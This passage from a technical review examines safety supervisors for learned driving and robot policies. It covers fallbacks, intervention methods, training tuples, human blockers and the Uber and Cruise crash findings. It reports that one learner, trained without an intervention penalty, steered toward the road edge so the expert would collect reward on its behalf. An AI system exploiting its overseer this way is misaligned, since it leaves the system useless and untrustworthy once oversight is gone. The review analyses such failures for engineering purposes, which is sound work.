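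All three methods were equally safe in the benchmark, and this is the result most likely to generalize. If the check is sound, engineers can choose among the methods based on how well the car drives with each.

### Choosing a fallback

All three methods need a fallback for states in which they find no approved action. The fallback has to work in a situation that is already difficult, so it matters a good deal whether the supervisor has verified it beforehand.

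#### The last verified plan

A supervisor can prepare the fallback one step ahead. Before each step, it appends a complete stopping manoeuvre to the next piece of the proposed plan and checks the combination. If the combination passes, the supervisor stores the stopping manoeuvre and lets the car carry out that piece of the plan. If the next proposal fails, the car follows the stored manoeuvre.

In the queue example, a car travels at 20 m/s and needs 40 metres to stop. At a gap of 43 metres, the policy proposes to keep speed for a tenth of a second. This would leave 41 metres, enough to stop under full braking, so the supervisor approves the proposal and stores that braking plan. At 41 metres, the policy proposes to keep speed again. The supervisor rejects this proposal because it would leave only 39 metres, and the car carries out the stored plan, stopping with a metre to spare.

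*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) uses this scheme for robots, and *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies it to cars that can't see all of the traffic around them. The stored plan stays valid because the supervisor checked it against everything that others might do in the meantime. However, the 2026 planner limits those possibilities by assuming that others follow traffic rules, so a driver who breaks them could invalidate the plan.

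Stored plans also help when a planner runs out of computing time. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) gives three options for that case: the latest safe trajectory from the unfinished calculation, a part of the previous solution that is still safe, or a separately planned stop.

#### Full braking

Full braking needs almost no computation, and it lowers the impact speed even if the car can no longer avoid hitting something ahead. *Mosaic* (2026) combines a learned planner with a rule-based one and resorts to an emergency stop if both planners' plans fail verification. The car brakes in a straight line, and the stop itself doesn't have to pass verification.

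Braking in a straight line is a problem in bends. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s needs 25 metres to stop. In a bend with a radius of 150 metres, a straight line of that length ends about 2 metres outside the curve, which is more than half a lane width.

Hard braking can also endanger the car behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s, 20 metres apart, and the follower reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s². If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the follower would need a gap of 38 metres to avoid a collision. If the front car brakes at 3 m/s², the gap shrinks by only 3 metres, but the front car takes 104 metres to stop instead of 39.

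#### Lane keeping with slowing

In the highway study by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, the fallback is a verified cruise controller that stays in the lane and adjusts its speed to the car ahead. The policy can't choose this controller itself.

This fallback disturbs traffic less than an emergency stop, but it helps little when the danger comes from the side. Halfway through a lane change, the controller must also first choose which lane to keep. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff prevent the policy from abandoning a lane change once it has begun, whereas the Ford supervisor steers the car back if the gap closes.

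When a car has enough following distance, lane keeping is the better of the two simple manoeuvres. Full braking makes sense when there is too little room for anything else. A stored plan can contain either manoeuvre, and its advantage is that the supervisor has already checked it in nearly the same situation.

If the car can't continue its journey, stopping in the lane may not be enough, so the usual aim is a minimal risk condition, such as being stopped on the hard shoulder. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, warns that a failsafe manoeuvre may itself cause a collision if other road users don't behave as assumed.

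### When the policy gets control back

Many supervisors return control to the policy as soon as a new proposal passes. This keeps interventions short, but if the policy keeps proposing the same action, the car may brake for a tenth of a second, accelerate for the next tenth and then brake again.

*AutoAgent0* (2026), a system that supervises a driving policy and plans recovery manoeuvres for it, avoids this by committing to a manoeuvre once it has passed verification. While the car carries it out, simpler safety guards check for new hazards and lack of progress, and can trigger braking or a new plan. When the manoeuvre is complete, the system checks the policy's proposals again. If one passes, the policy resumes control. Otherwise, the system plans another recovery.

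### When no action passes

A supervisor with a safety proof runs out of approved actions only if one of the proof's assumptions fails, but a supervisor without one can run out in ordinary traffic, as the 2019 lane-changing supervisor does.

Either way, the car must take an action the supervisor has not approved. *AutoAgent0* brakes conservatively, but according to its description, this braking lacks the assurance of a verified plan. Earlier systems pick the action with the lowest predicted risk, hand control to a policy trained to reduce risk, or keep the current speed.

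*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) sets out a sequence of responses, to be tried in order until one succeeds:

1. Stop with a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance for all permitted operating conditions.
2. Reverse to the most recent state in which some action passed.
3. Plan again with more candidates and a shorter horizon.
4. Ask a human to take over remotely.

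If the safe stop is always available, as the design assumes, the later responses are mainly for getting the robot moving again. Reversing is hardly an option on a highway, and a shorter horizon lets more plans pass partly because the check covers less of what follows. The same paper argues that researchers should report how often a robot uses each response alongside its collision rate, since a robot that is safe only because it stops constantly isn't useful.

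### Intervening earlier and less abruptly

Interventions are often abrupt because the supervisor waits until the last moment. Thumm and colleagues traced this partly to the policy and the supervisor working at different speeds. Their policy chooses an action that lasts for several of the supervisor's steps, but the supervisor approves one step at a time and may have to interrupt the action before it finishes.

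In the earlier example, a car approaches the queue at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s². At a gap of 55 metres, the policy chooses to keep its speed for one second. A supervisor that checks every tenth of a second approves this seven times, until the gap is 41 metres, and then brakes fully. *Proactive replacement* tests the whole second at the start. Keeping speed would leave only 35 metres, too short a distance to stop in, so the supervisor looks for another action. Braking at 3 m/s² would pass, because after one second the car would be travelling at 17 m/s and need 29 metres to stop, with 36.5 available.

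Thumm and colleagues replace a rejected action with random ones, trying up to a set number until one passes. If none does, the robot performs a neutral action, such as staying still. They also test *proactive projection*, which looks for the farthest point the robot can reach on the straight line towards its intended position without entering an area that an obstacle could occupy. The ordinary supervisor keeps running with both methods, so the robot's safety doesn't depend on either of them.

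In a simulated task with a robot arm near a moving person, failsafe manoeuvres occurred in 2.5% of the policy's decisions. Random replacement and projection each reduced this to about 0.25%. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it only slightly. When simulated robots had to navigate among obstacles, projection still worked well, but random replacement often failed to find an action that passed.

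The tenfold reduction counts only failsafe manoeuvres. Proactive changes are also interventions in the sense used here, because the robot does something other than what the policy proposed. The method makes interventions gentler, but these figures don't show that it makes them less frequent.

#### Slowing down on the planned path

If a policy proposes a whole trajectory, the supervisor can keep the path and change only the speed. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) does this for robot arms that learn by imitating people. It argues that pushing the arm off its path puts it in situations missing from the demonstrations, where the policy is likely to fail.

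In three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, the arm succeeded in 69% of trials on average when it slowed down along its path and was not allowed to touch the obstacle while moving. With a control barrier function, which steers the arm away from the obstacle, it succeeded in 4%. With an unsafe controller that had no such limits, it succeeded in 91%.

Römer and colleagues withheld the arm's speed from the policy so that slowing down wouldn't disrupt it. Driving policies usually need to know the car's speed, so an unexpected slowdown could itself be unfamiliar to them. Slowing down on the same path also can't help a car that has to move out of another car's way.

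#### Blending the two actions

A supervisor can also bring in the safe action gradually. Cao and colleagues mix the policy's action a with the action a_safe of a trusted controller:

ã = (1 − λ)·a + λ·a_safe.

The weight λ depends on a safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the safe set and 0 at its boundary:

λ = (e^(p(1−m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1).

Training adjusts p, which determines how late the safe controller gains influence. Suppose the policy calls for accelerating at 1 m/s², the safe controller calls for braking at 4 m/s², and m = 0.3. With p = 2, the safe controller's weight λ is 0.48 and the car brakes at about 1.4 m/s². With p = 6, λ is 0.16 and the car still accelerates slightly. At the boundary λ is always 1, so the safe controller takes over completely. Blending also reduces random exploration near the boundary, because it multiplies the policy's random variation by 1 − λ.

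Cao and colleagues tested the method, AutoSafe, on four simulated control tasks, with five training runs each, and it never violated a safety limit. On a quadrotor task, it earned far more reward than abrupt switching to the same kind of safe controller (741 against 17.5), and switching also led to some violations. The difference on a walking robot was small relative to the variation between runs, and abrupt switching did slightly better at regulating blood glucose.

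None of these tasks is driving, where mixing two actions can be dangerous. If the policy steers left around an obstacle and the safe controller steers right, the average steers straight at it. Cao and colleagues argue that a mixture of two valid actions is also valid, but "valid" here means that the machine can physically carry out the action, not that the action is safe. Blending is more plausible for speed control, where an action between accelerating and braking makes sense.

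### Policies that propose several plans

Some policies propose several distinct plans with different probabilities. As in the obstacle example, a supervisor that considers only the most probable plan may stop the car even though another plan would work.

Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, compute one trajectory from all the plans together. Each plan m has a weight α_m and a normal distribution N around its planned trajectory μ_m, with a spread Σ_m. Among the trajectories that satisfy the safety constraints, the filter looks for the trajectory x with the highest value of

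P(x) = Σ α_m·N(x; μ_m, Σ_m).

A trajectory scores well if it is close to a plan with a large weight. If an obstacle blocks the most probable plan, the best permitted trajectory may lie near another plan. A path halfway between two widely separated plans scores poorly, so the filter doesn't average a plan that goes left with one that goes right.

Jun and Joa tested their filter in 100 simulated parking scenarios with static obstacles and four parking spaces. The car had 50 seconds to reach any space. In half of the scenarios, a wall blocked the plans that were most probable at first. They compared the filter with one that follows only the most probable plan and one that corrects each plan separately and then picks the best. The table gives the number of successes out of 50 for horizons of one and two seconds.

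| Filter | Wall, 1 s | Wall, 2 s | No wall, 1 s | No wall, 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable plan only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Each plan separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| All plans together | 48 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

The combined filter took about 80 milliseconds per step with four plans, within the simulation's 100-millisecond time step. Correcting each plan separately took 237 milliseconds with the wall and 351 without it.

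No filter caused a collision, but this is weak evidence of safety in traffic. The simulated car moves at no more than 3 m/s, and its model lets it stop within a single step, so any filter could avoid a collision by stopping the car. The filters differed in whether the car made progress. Jun and Joa state their method does not guarantee recursive feasibility, and they leave moving obstacles to future work. On a road, the other plan would also have to remain available while the car switches to it.

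## How interventions change what the policy learns

When a supervisor replaces an action during training, the car carries out a different action from the one the policy proposed. The next state and the reward in the learning tuple come from the executed action, and the designer has to decide whether to record that action or the proposed one with them. That decision affects how well the policy learns and how it would drive without the supervisor.

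### Four ways to record a rejected lane change

Suppose a car is following a lorry and the policy proposes to move left. Another car is approaching in the left lane, so the supervisor rejects the proposal and the car stays in its lane. The reward for this step is 1. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the network estimates that the next state, s′, is worth 10. Before the update, the network values moving left at 12 and staying in the lane at 10, which is why the policy proposed the lane change.

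Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four learning tuples. The table shows the value that each tuple moves the network's estimates towards, using a penalty of 2 for tuples that include a penalty.

| Learning tuple | Stored record | Moving left | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | (s, left, s′, 1) | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | not updated |
| Proposed action with penalty | (s, left, s′, 1 − 2) | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 | not updated |
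| Executed action | (s, stay, s′, 1) | not updated (12) | 10 |
| Both | the second and third records | 8 | 10 |

If the policy is trained on its proposed action with no penalty for interventions, proposing a move left becomes worth exactly as much as proposing to stay, because in this state the car stays in its lane either way. The policy then has no reason to stop proposing the lane change. A penalty for interventions makes that proposal worth less than staying.

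A record of the executed action correctly describes what the car did, but the algorithm learns nothing directly from it about the lane change. The estimate of 12 may persist, because the supervisor blocks the lane change every time and the car never gains the experience that would correct the estimate. Storing both records solves this problem.

Some driving supervisors use a harsher version of the penalty, in which the record ends at the intervention. The 2019 lane-changing supervisor stores the rejected action with a collision penalty and no next state. Evans and colleagues treat every intervention on their racing car as the end of an episode, although the car keeps driving. In the example, the estimate for moving left would then be −2 instead of 8, because the reward the car earns afterwards no longer counts. The policy abandons rejected actions sooner, but each false alarm also harms its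 learning more.

Masking largely avoids the question. If the policy can choose only among approved manoeuvres, the proposed action and the executed action are the same.

### Why the learning algorithm matters

An off-policy algorithm can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose. The network in the example works this way, since it estimates an action's value regardless of what selected it. The executed action is therefore valid training data, even when the supervisor chose it.

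An on-policy algorithm such as PPO assumes its data come from the current policy. It makes actions more probable if they turned out better than expected, and less probable if they turned out worse. Suppose the policy chooses to move left with probability 0.8, stay with 0.1 and brake with 0.1, and the supervisor replaces every move left with staying. If the algorithm stores executed actions, 90% of its records show the car staying, although the policy would choose this only 10% of the time, so staying counts nine times as heavily in the update as it should.

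Storing the proposed action keeps the data consistent with the policy. The algorithm effectively treats the supervisor as part of an environment where steering left near another car does nothing. This works well as long as the supervisor remains in place.

Storing the proposed action may not be enough for some algorithms. Krasowski and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Gros and others, which found that when a supervisor uses projection, Q-learning, the off-policy method in the example, needs no change if it stores the proposed action. The analysis found that methods that adjust the policy directly should also account for the projection when they calculate the update. Krasowski and colleagues say it is unclear whether this correction is necessary in practice or whether a penalty is enough.

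### The case for a penalty

Krasowski and colleagues also compared the four tuples in their quadrotor benchmark. The tuple with the proposed action and a penalty gave the highest average reward and the lowest intervention rate, both with replacement and with projection. Policies trained on it earned more reward than the average policy trained without a supervisor.

Among the other tuples, storing the proposed action without a penalty worked much worse with projection than with replacement. Storing the executed action, alone or together with the penalised tuple, helped with projection but hurt with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes the action more than projection does, so the executed action is less likely to be one the policy would have chosen. The effect was prominent with PPO, as expected from the on-policy argument. They recommend using the penalty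 where possible and storing the executed action only with off-policy algorithms.

A penalty may help when training with projection because of action aliasing, described in the previous section. If the check approves only accelerations of −1 m/s² or below, a penalty proportional to the size of the correction would be three times as large for a proposal of 2 m/s² as for one of 0, so the policy could learn in which direction to improve. In the benchmark, even a constant penalty improved training.

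Before this comparison, researchers had not agreed on which tuple to use. Of the 17 general-purpose methods in the survey that use replacement or projection, six add a penalty, five store the proposed action without a penalty, and two store only the executed action. The rest use a special algorithm, do not train with the supervisor, or have no tuple listed.

The quadrotor result may not carry over to traffic. Krasowski and colleagues warn that other tasks may need a carefully tuned penalty, and that a policy could learn to avoid the penalty without doing the task. A car can often avoid interventions by staying far behind other vehicles. Because a penalty also discourages actions that the check rejected by mistake, the intervention rate can fall without the car driving more safely.

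One driving experiment supports penalizing interventions. Kuutti and colleagues trained a car-following policy under safety cages, which enforce minimum braking, and subtracted 0.1 from the reward whenever a cage intervened. This penalty was small, since a good policy earns about 1 per step. Training reached its best performance sooner with the penalty than with the cages alone, but both policies ended at the same level as one trained without cages. They do not specify whether the stored action was the policy's braking or the harder braking the cages imposed.

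### Taking the safety cages off

A low intervention rate at the end of training suggests that the policy may no longer need its supervisor. Kuutti and colleagues tested this directly by having all their policies drive with the supervisor switched off.

Each policy trained for 5,000 drives of up to five minutes. The policy without cages crashed 30 times during training, and the one with cages and the penalty never crashed. Two more policies had a much smaller network and deliberately poor settings, to test whether the cages help a weak learner. Each policy then drove 120 test scenarios, ten hours in total, with ordinary traffic and occasional emergency braking by the car ahead.

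| Policy, tested without cages | Collisions | Shortest headway | Shortest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network, trained without cages | 0 | 1.53 s | 15.3 m |
| Large network, trained with cages | 0 | 1.69 s | 13.4 m |
| Small network, trained without cages | 120 | 0 s | 0 m |
| Small network, trained with cages | 0 | 0.79 s | 5.8 m |

The cages made little difference to the large network's final policy. Its shortest headway improved, but its shortest gap got worse. The gap is the weaker evidence because it probably occurred while the car was still getting up to speed. At a headway of at least 1.69 seconds, a gap of 13.4 metres means the car was travelling at no more than 7.9 m/s, although the car ahead never went slower than 17 m/s.

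When trained without cages, the small network crashed in every scenario, so it had not learned to drive. Training with cages kept it in situations it could learn from, and it then drove without them. But its shortest headway was 0.79 seconds, which is far below the two seconds the reward encouraged and short enough that the cages would have intervened.

Kuutti and colleagues also used an adversary, a second learned policy that controlled the car ahead and earned more reward the closer the follower came. They trained three adversaries against each policy in each of two speed ranges. Both large networks kept a safe distance. The one trained with cages kept a slightly longer headway on average, and its headway varied much less. The small network trained without cages kept crashing. The small network trained with cages avoided collisions, but adversaries that could slow to 12 m/s, below the speeds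 used in training, reduced the network's headway considerably.

These tests are good evidence that a supervisor can help a policy learn to follow a car. But they involved only one lane and one other vehicle, and the policy only had to control its speed.

### The racing car without its supervisor

Evans and colleagues removed the supervisor from a physical vehicle, a small racing car that learned to steer from 20 laser distance measurements. The only reward was −1 for each intervention, so the best possible score was zero. This reward worked because the car's speed was fixed at 2 m/s. A policy that also controlled the speed could have earned a perfect score by standing still.

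In simulation, policies trained on four scaled-down Formula 1 tracks, either with a supervisor or with ordinary training, in which the car crashed and restarted. The supervisor rarely had to intervene after about 4,000 steps, and supervised training ended at 6,000. Ordinary training ran for 40,000 steps. Policies from both methods then drove 20 laps without a supervisor in each of three repetitions on every track. The policies trained with the supervisor were faster and completed more laps on all four tracks. On the Monaco track, they completed 95% of laps, compared with 70% for ordinary training.

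That 95% means the car failed three of 60 laps without the supervisor, on the same track where the policy had trained. No lap had ended in a crash while the supervisor was on.

For the physical test, one policy trained on the car itself for about 800 steps. The other trained for 30,000 steps in a simulation of the same track before moving to the car. Both then drove on that track and on a smaller one that was new to both.

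| Measured on the physical car | Training track, simulator-trained | Training track, car-trained | New track, simulator-trained | New track, car-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance per lap | 65.7 m | 61.6 m | 18.8 m | 17.3 m |
| Lap time | 35.5 s | 32.5 s | 12.8 s | 10.1 s |
| Mean steering angle | 0.22 rad | 0.06 rad | 0.31 rad | 0.09 rad |

The car-trained policy drove a shorter and much smoother path on both tracks. The paper's text gives 65.0 and 59.8 metres for the physical car on the training track, but its table lists these as simulation results. The reported lap time of 10.1 seconds on the new track is less reliable, because 17.3 metres at the stated speed of 1.5 m/s should take 11.5 seconds.

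Evans and colleagues attribute the improvement to training on the real car, which avoids the differences between simulator and reality. The reward probably contributed too, because the simulator-trained policy was rewarded for progress along the track. The policies trained with the supervisor also steered far more smoothly when both methods were tested in simulation, where those differences couldn't affect the result. The paper doesn't report how many laps the real car drove without its supervisor, so the experiment gives no crash rate for it.

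### Why the guarantee does not carry over

Cao and Borrelli (2026) argue in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* that a policy trained under a safety filter does not inherit the filter's guarantee. The guarantee applies to the filter's output. Without the filter, the car carries out the policy's own action unchecked. Cao and Borrelli conclude that the filter has to stay on after training.

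Training can make unsafe proposals rare, but it can't show that none remain. The Ford highway policy still triggered its supervisor occasionally after learning from its rejected actions. Supervision can also limit the policy's experience of unsafe states. The racing car's supervisor always turned it away before it reached a state from which it would hit the barrier, so the policy had no training experience of those states. Krasowski and colleagues note that an unsupervised policy may sometimes have more information about its environment because it has explored unsafe actions.

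Cao and Borrelli therefore try to build safety into the policy itself. Their policy imitates an expert controller that drives a simulated racing car, and training alternates between two kinds of step:

1. An imitation step moves the policy's actions towards the expert's.
2. Several safety steps move the policy's actions towards the nearest actions the filter would accept. The algorithm recalculates these after every step.

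If π(x) is the policy's action in state x and Π(π(x)) is the nearest accepted action, the safety steps reduce the average of

½·‖π(x) − Π(π(x))‖²

over a set of training states. The filter accepts an action if the car could afterwards brake and steer to the centre line without leaving the track. In each round, one imitation step precedes up to eight safety steps.

The researchers tested the finished policies without a filter, from 120 starting positions for each training run. They counted an episode as a violation if the car left the track limits or turned more than 90 degrees away from the track's direction.

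| Training method | Episodes with a violation | Mean lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Imitating the expert with its filter on | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Adding a safety penalty to the imitation objective, best setting | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Alternating imitation and safety steps | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

The second row is relevant to the choice of learning tuple. The filtered expert never violated the limits, so the policy learned only from safe actions, but it still violated the limits in one episode out of 15. Learning from safe executed actions is not enough to make a policy safe, because the policy copies them imperfectly and then reaches states that the examples don't cover.

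Alternating the steps reduced violations to 7 in 720 episodes, with no loss of speed. Cao and Borrelli prove that, under certain conditions, the policy's actions approach the accepted set in the training states, but those conditions did not hold in the racing task. There, the filter had to correct the action in only 6–7.5% of the states used in the safety steps. All states share one network, so correcting the action in one state changes the actions in others. In the racing task, 88–95% of the squared change in actions fell on states that needed no correction.

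The improvement came mainly from better data. During training, the policy drove and the expert labelled the states it visited, so a safer policy collected different examples. Ordinary imitation policies trained from scratch on the final data from safety-trained runs had violations in 3.6% of episodes, compared with 31% for those trained on the data from ordinary imitation runs.

Cao and Borrelli still recommend a filter as a fallback on the finished car because their guarantees cover only the training states. Their experiment suggests that engineers should use the supervisor during training to make interventions rare, and keep it on afterward. The policy learned by imitation, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work with reinforcement learning.

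### A person who blocks actions

A person can often recognise danger without writing down a definition of it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) tested this idea on two Atari games in *Trial without Error*. They counted it as a catastrophe if the program moved its paddle into a zone at the bottom of the screen in Pong, or shot its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders.

Their method has three phases:

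1. A person watches every proposed action, replaces catastrophic ones with safe ones, and gives the program a penalty in place of the reward.
2. A neural network, the blocker, learns from these decisions which actions the person would block. The researchers choose its threshold so that it misses as few catastrophes as possible, at the price of more false alarms.
3. The blocker takes over from the person, and the program continues to learn.

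The person supervised for about four hours. After that, the blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games. Without oversight, there were more than 10,000 catastrophes per game.

Saunders and colleagues understate the human effort saved in Space Invaders. Labelling about 40,000 frames took four hours, and training took 5 million frames, or 125 times as many. Supervising all of training at that rate would take 500 hours, but the paper puts it at 125.

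A comparison in the same experiment shows why the blocker stays on permanently. A second program received the same penalties without having its actions blocked, and it caused fewer catastrophes as it learned but never stopped causing them. Saunders and colleagues explain that once a program avoids an action, its recent experience no longer contains examples of the penalty, so the network gradually forgets that the action is bad and tries it again. A driving policy that keeps learning after its supervisor is removed could have the same problem.

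Both catastrophes were simple to recognise on the screen, and Saunders and colleagues limit their claim to such cases. The blocker is also learned, so it can fail in situations that the person never saw, and the situations the program encounters change as it improves. The person labelled fewer than three frames per second, which is feasible in a game that runs in slow motion but too slow for a moving car.

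### An expert who takes over

In driving, a supervisor can both block an action and demonstrate how to get out of the situation, as a driving instructor does by taking the wheel. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) use both the learner's own driving and these demonstrations to train the policy. The expert in their main experiments was another policy rather than a person. They had trained it at length with a specially adjusted reward.

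The expert assigns a probability to every possible action. If the probability of the learner's proposed action is below a threshold η, the expert's action replaces it. This rule checks whether the expert would plausibly do the same thing, not whether the action is safe. With a rule based on the distance to other vehicles and the road's edge, the resulting policy succeeded in 57% of test drives, compared with 85% under the probability rule.

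When the expert takes over, the algorithm raises the estimated value of the expert's action and lowers the estimated value of the learner's. It also penalizes interventions, as the penalty tuple does, but the size of the penalty varies. It grows while interventions exceed a limit of 20 per drive and shrinks when they fall below it.

The learner trained for about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving, on 100 simulated road layouts with traffic and obstacles. Peng and colleagues then tested it without the expert on 50 new layouts.

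| Policy | Test drives completed | Collisions per test drive |
|---|---|---|
| The expert | 86% | 1.26 |
| Learner trained with the expert | 85% | 0.56 |
| Constrained training without an expert (SAC-Lagrangian) | 65% | 2.21 |
| Learner without the limit on interventions | 0% | 1.00 |

The last row shows what can happen when interventions carry no penalty. The learner steered straight for the edge of the road, where the expert took over and earned the reward on the learner's behalf. This policy looked successful during training but left the road on every drive without the expert.

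Peng and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the expected number of failures during training, with later failures counting for less:

V ≤ ε/(1 − γ) · (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ)).

Here ε is the largest probability that the expert acts unsafely in any one step, and K measures how many actions the expert accepts. The bound is loose, since the first two terms alone allow 2.1 failures when ε = 0.001, γ = 0.99 and η = 0.05. The measured result is more convincing because collisions during training stayed close to zero. But training was less safe and the learner earned less reward with experts that completed only 60% or 30% of their own test drives.

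In a small additional trial, a person replaced the expert policy, watching the learner drive and taking over with a steering wheel when necessary. After 15,000 steps, or about 50 minutes at the same rate, the learner completed 90% of its test drives. SAC-Lagrangian needed 185,000 steps to reach 94% and accumulated a collision cost of 452.5 during training, compared with 6.1 for the learner with a human supervisor. A policy that only imitated 15,000 steps of the person's own driving completed none of its test drives. The trial involved one person and one map, so it mainly shows that the human workload can be manageable.

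### Reducing the human effort

Fifty minutes of constant attention is still tiring, and harder driving tasks would need more. *Human as AI Mentor* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) cites exhaustion as a limit of long human supervision. Its method keeps the takeovers but does not need a hand-written reward. It estimates how good an action is from when the person takes over and what the person then does. Training also aims to reduce the number of takeovers and discourages manoeuvres, such as sudden braking, that disturb the human drivers behind.

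Some more recent designs, like the 2026 active-learning system described earlier, request help only when needed. Others train the supervisor as well as the policy, as in the 2026 lane-changing study that used a teacher.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor learned from a definition of failure and some initial data. Several neural networks first learn to model how the system will respond to each action. The algorithm treats this model as unreliable where the networks' predictions disagree. The supervisor, a safety filter, then trains entirely inside the model, where failures do no harm. It receives a reward of 1 for each step in which the system stays safe and within the reliable region, and a large penalty if the system leaves that region.

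The control policy trains with this filter on and collects data that improve the model. The reliable region then grows, so the next filter can allow more actions. By contrast, the blocker in the Atari experiment never changed after its initial training. Eisele and colleagues report at least 100 times fewer failures during training than established safe-learning methods, with equal or better performance. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and controlling a simulated two-legged walker, which are much simpler to model than traffic. The policy is trained to maximize the reward it earns with the filter in place, so it never has to learn to be safe without it.

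## How supervisors fail

A safety proof applies only when its assumptions hold, and many supervisors have no proof. Reports on two crashes on public roads describe in unusual detail what can go wrong. They are evidence about safety layers because they examine how the cars handled emergencies. They do not cover how the driving software was trained, so they are not evidence about reinforcement learning.

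On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the probable cause as the human operator's distraction by a phone and lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

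On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car also hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging them about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise (2024) filed the engineering firm Exponent's technical analysis of the crash with a California regulator. The analysis was not an official investigation, and many of its technical details are blank.

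### Shared perception faults

A supervisor can check an action only against the objects it detects. If it uses the same perception module as the policy, any pedestrian the module misses is invisible to both. If the module misses one pedestrian in 1,000, adding a second, fully independent system with the same error rate would reduce the share that both miss to one in a million. With a shared module, the share stays at one in 1,000, however good the safety check is. In practice, separate perception systems usually fall somewhere in between, because darkness or rain can affect both.

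Uber's car first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, while travelling at 44 mph (about 20 m/s). Its software classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, switched between the two several times, and later changed the classification to bicycle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not calculate where the object was heading. It predicted that the pedestrian would stand still or travel along the neighbouring lane. A supervisor that used these predictions would have found nothing in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

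The standard remedy is a second system with its own sensors. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was such a system, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to the NTSB, the companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for which system's braking command took priority.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's walk with its own system switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 simulations and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results may be optimistic, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and Volvo specified pedestrian detection only for speeds up to 43 mph. But in a closed-course test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the same model of car also either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its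 radars' frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for which system takes priority, so that both could run together.

The Cruise car also had a perception problem. Its collision detector used the pedestrian's tracked position to determine which side of the car had been hit. Just before impact, the laser sensors that supplied this position detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the detector wrongly reported a side impact. The car finally stopped because of an unrelated signal. Its left rear wheel had not turned as far as the others, and the software treated this as a malfunction that required an immediate stop.

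### Wrong models of people and tyres

A supervisor with accurate perception still has to predict what other road users will do. Uber's software did not treat crossing the road outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian. It could predict such a crossing only from the person's movement, and only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. The NTSB considers this a foreseeable risk because Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and the operators encountered them regularly.

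Uber later changed its software to consider that someone might cross the road anywhere, and to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian.

The supervisor's model of the tyres can also be wrong. In the earlier queue example, the supervisor approves a gap of 41 metres because the car needs 40 to stop. If the road is slippery and the car can brake at only 3.9 m/s² instead of 5, it needs 51 metres and hits the queue at about 9 m/s. As with following distances, the supervisor can either assume 3.9 m/s² and intervene 11 metres too early on a dry road, or estimate the grip and risk being wrong.

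In Tempe, the software assumed too little braking. It limited braking to 7 m/s², although police determined that the car could average about 9 m/s² on that road. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping from that speed takes 27 metres at 7 m/s² and 21 metres at 9 m/s². The software correctly calculated that the car could not stop in time within the 7 m/s² limit, but at 9 m/s² it could just have stopped if the brakes had acted instantly.

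When Uber's software could not prevent a crash, it was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the impact. The NTSB concluded that this design increased the risk. The remedy is to brake as hard as possible even when a collision is unavoidable. Uber made this change, up to the software's braking limit, when it resumed testing.

### Correct verdicts that come too late

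The car keeps moving while the supervisor processes sensor data and runs its check, and while the brakes respond. The supervisor has to allow for this distance too, as the RSS following-distance rule does with its response time. In the queue example, a delay of 0.3 seconds raises the required gap from 40 to 46 metres. A check that ignores the delay approves every gap between those two values, although the car can no longer stop in time. The supervisor can avoid this error by checking the state the car will be in when the command takes effect.

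A supervisor can have very little time to prevent a collision, as the Cruise crash shows. Exponent calculated that the car had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid the pedestrian. The pedestrian landed in the car's lane at that moment, when the car was 6.55 metres from the point of contact, which left no time for detection. The car started to brake 0.25 seconds before contact and slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Exponent thinks a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian as well. A supervisor could have gained time only by acting before the pedestrian landed in the lane. The car was tracking both the pedestrian and the other vehicle, but its planner did not account for a possible collision between them.

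In Tempe, one second of the delay was deliberate. Uber had programmed the car to suppress braking for that long after it detected an emergency, while the software verified the hazard or the operator took over. The software did not alert the operator when this second began. During it, the car travelled about 19 of the remaining 22 metres.

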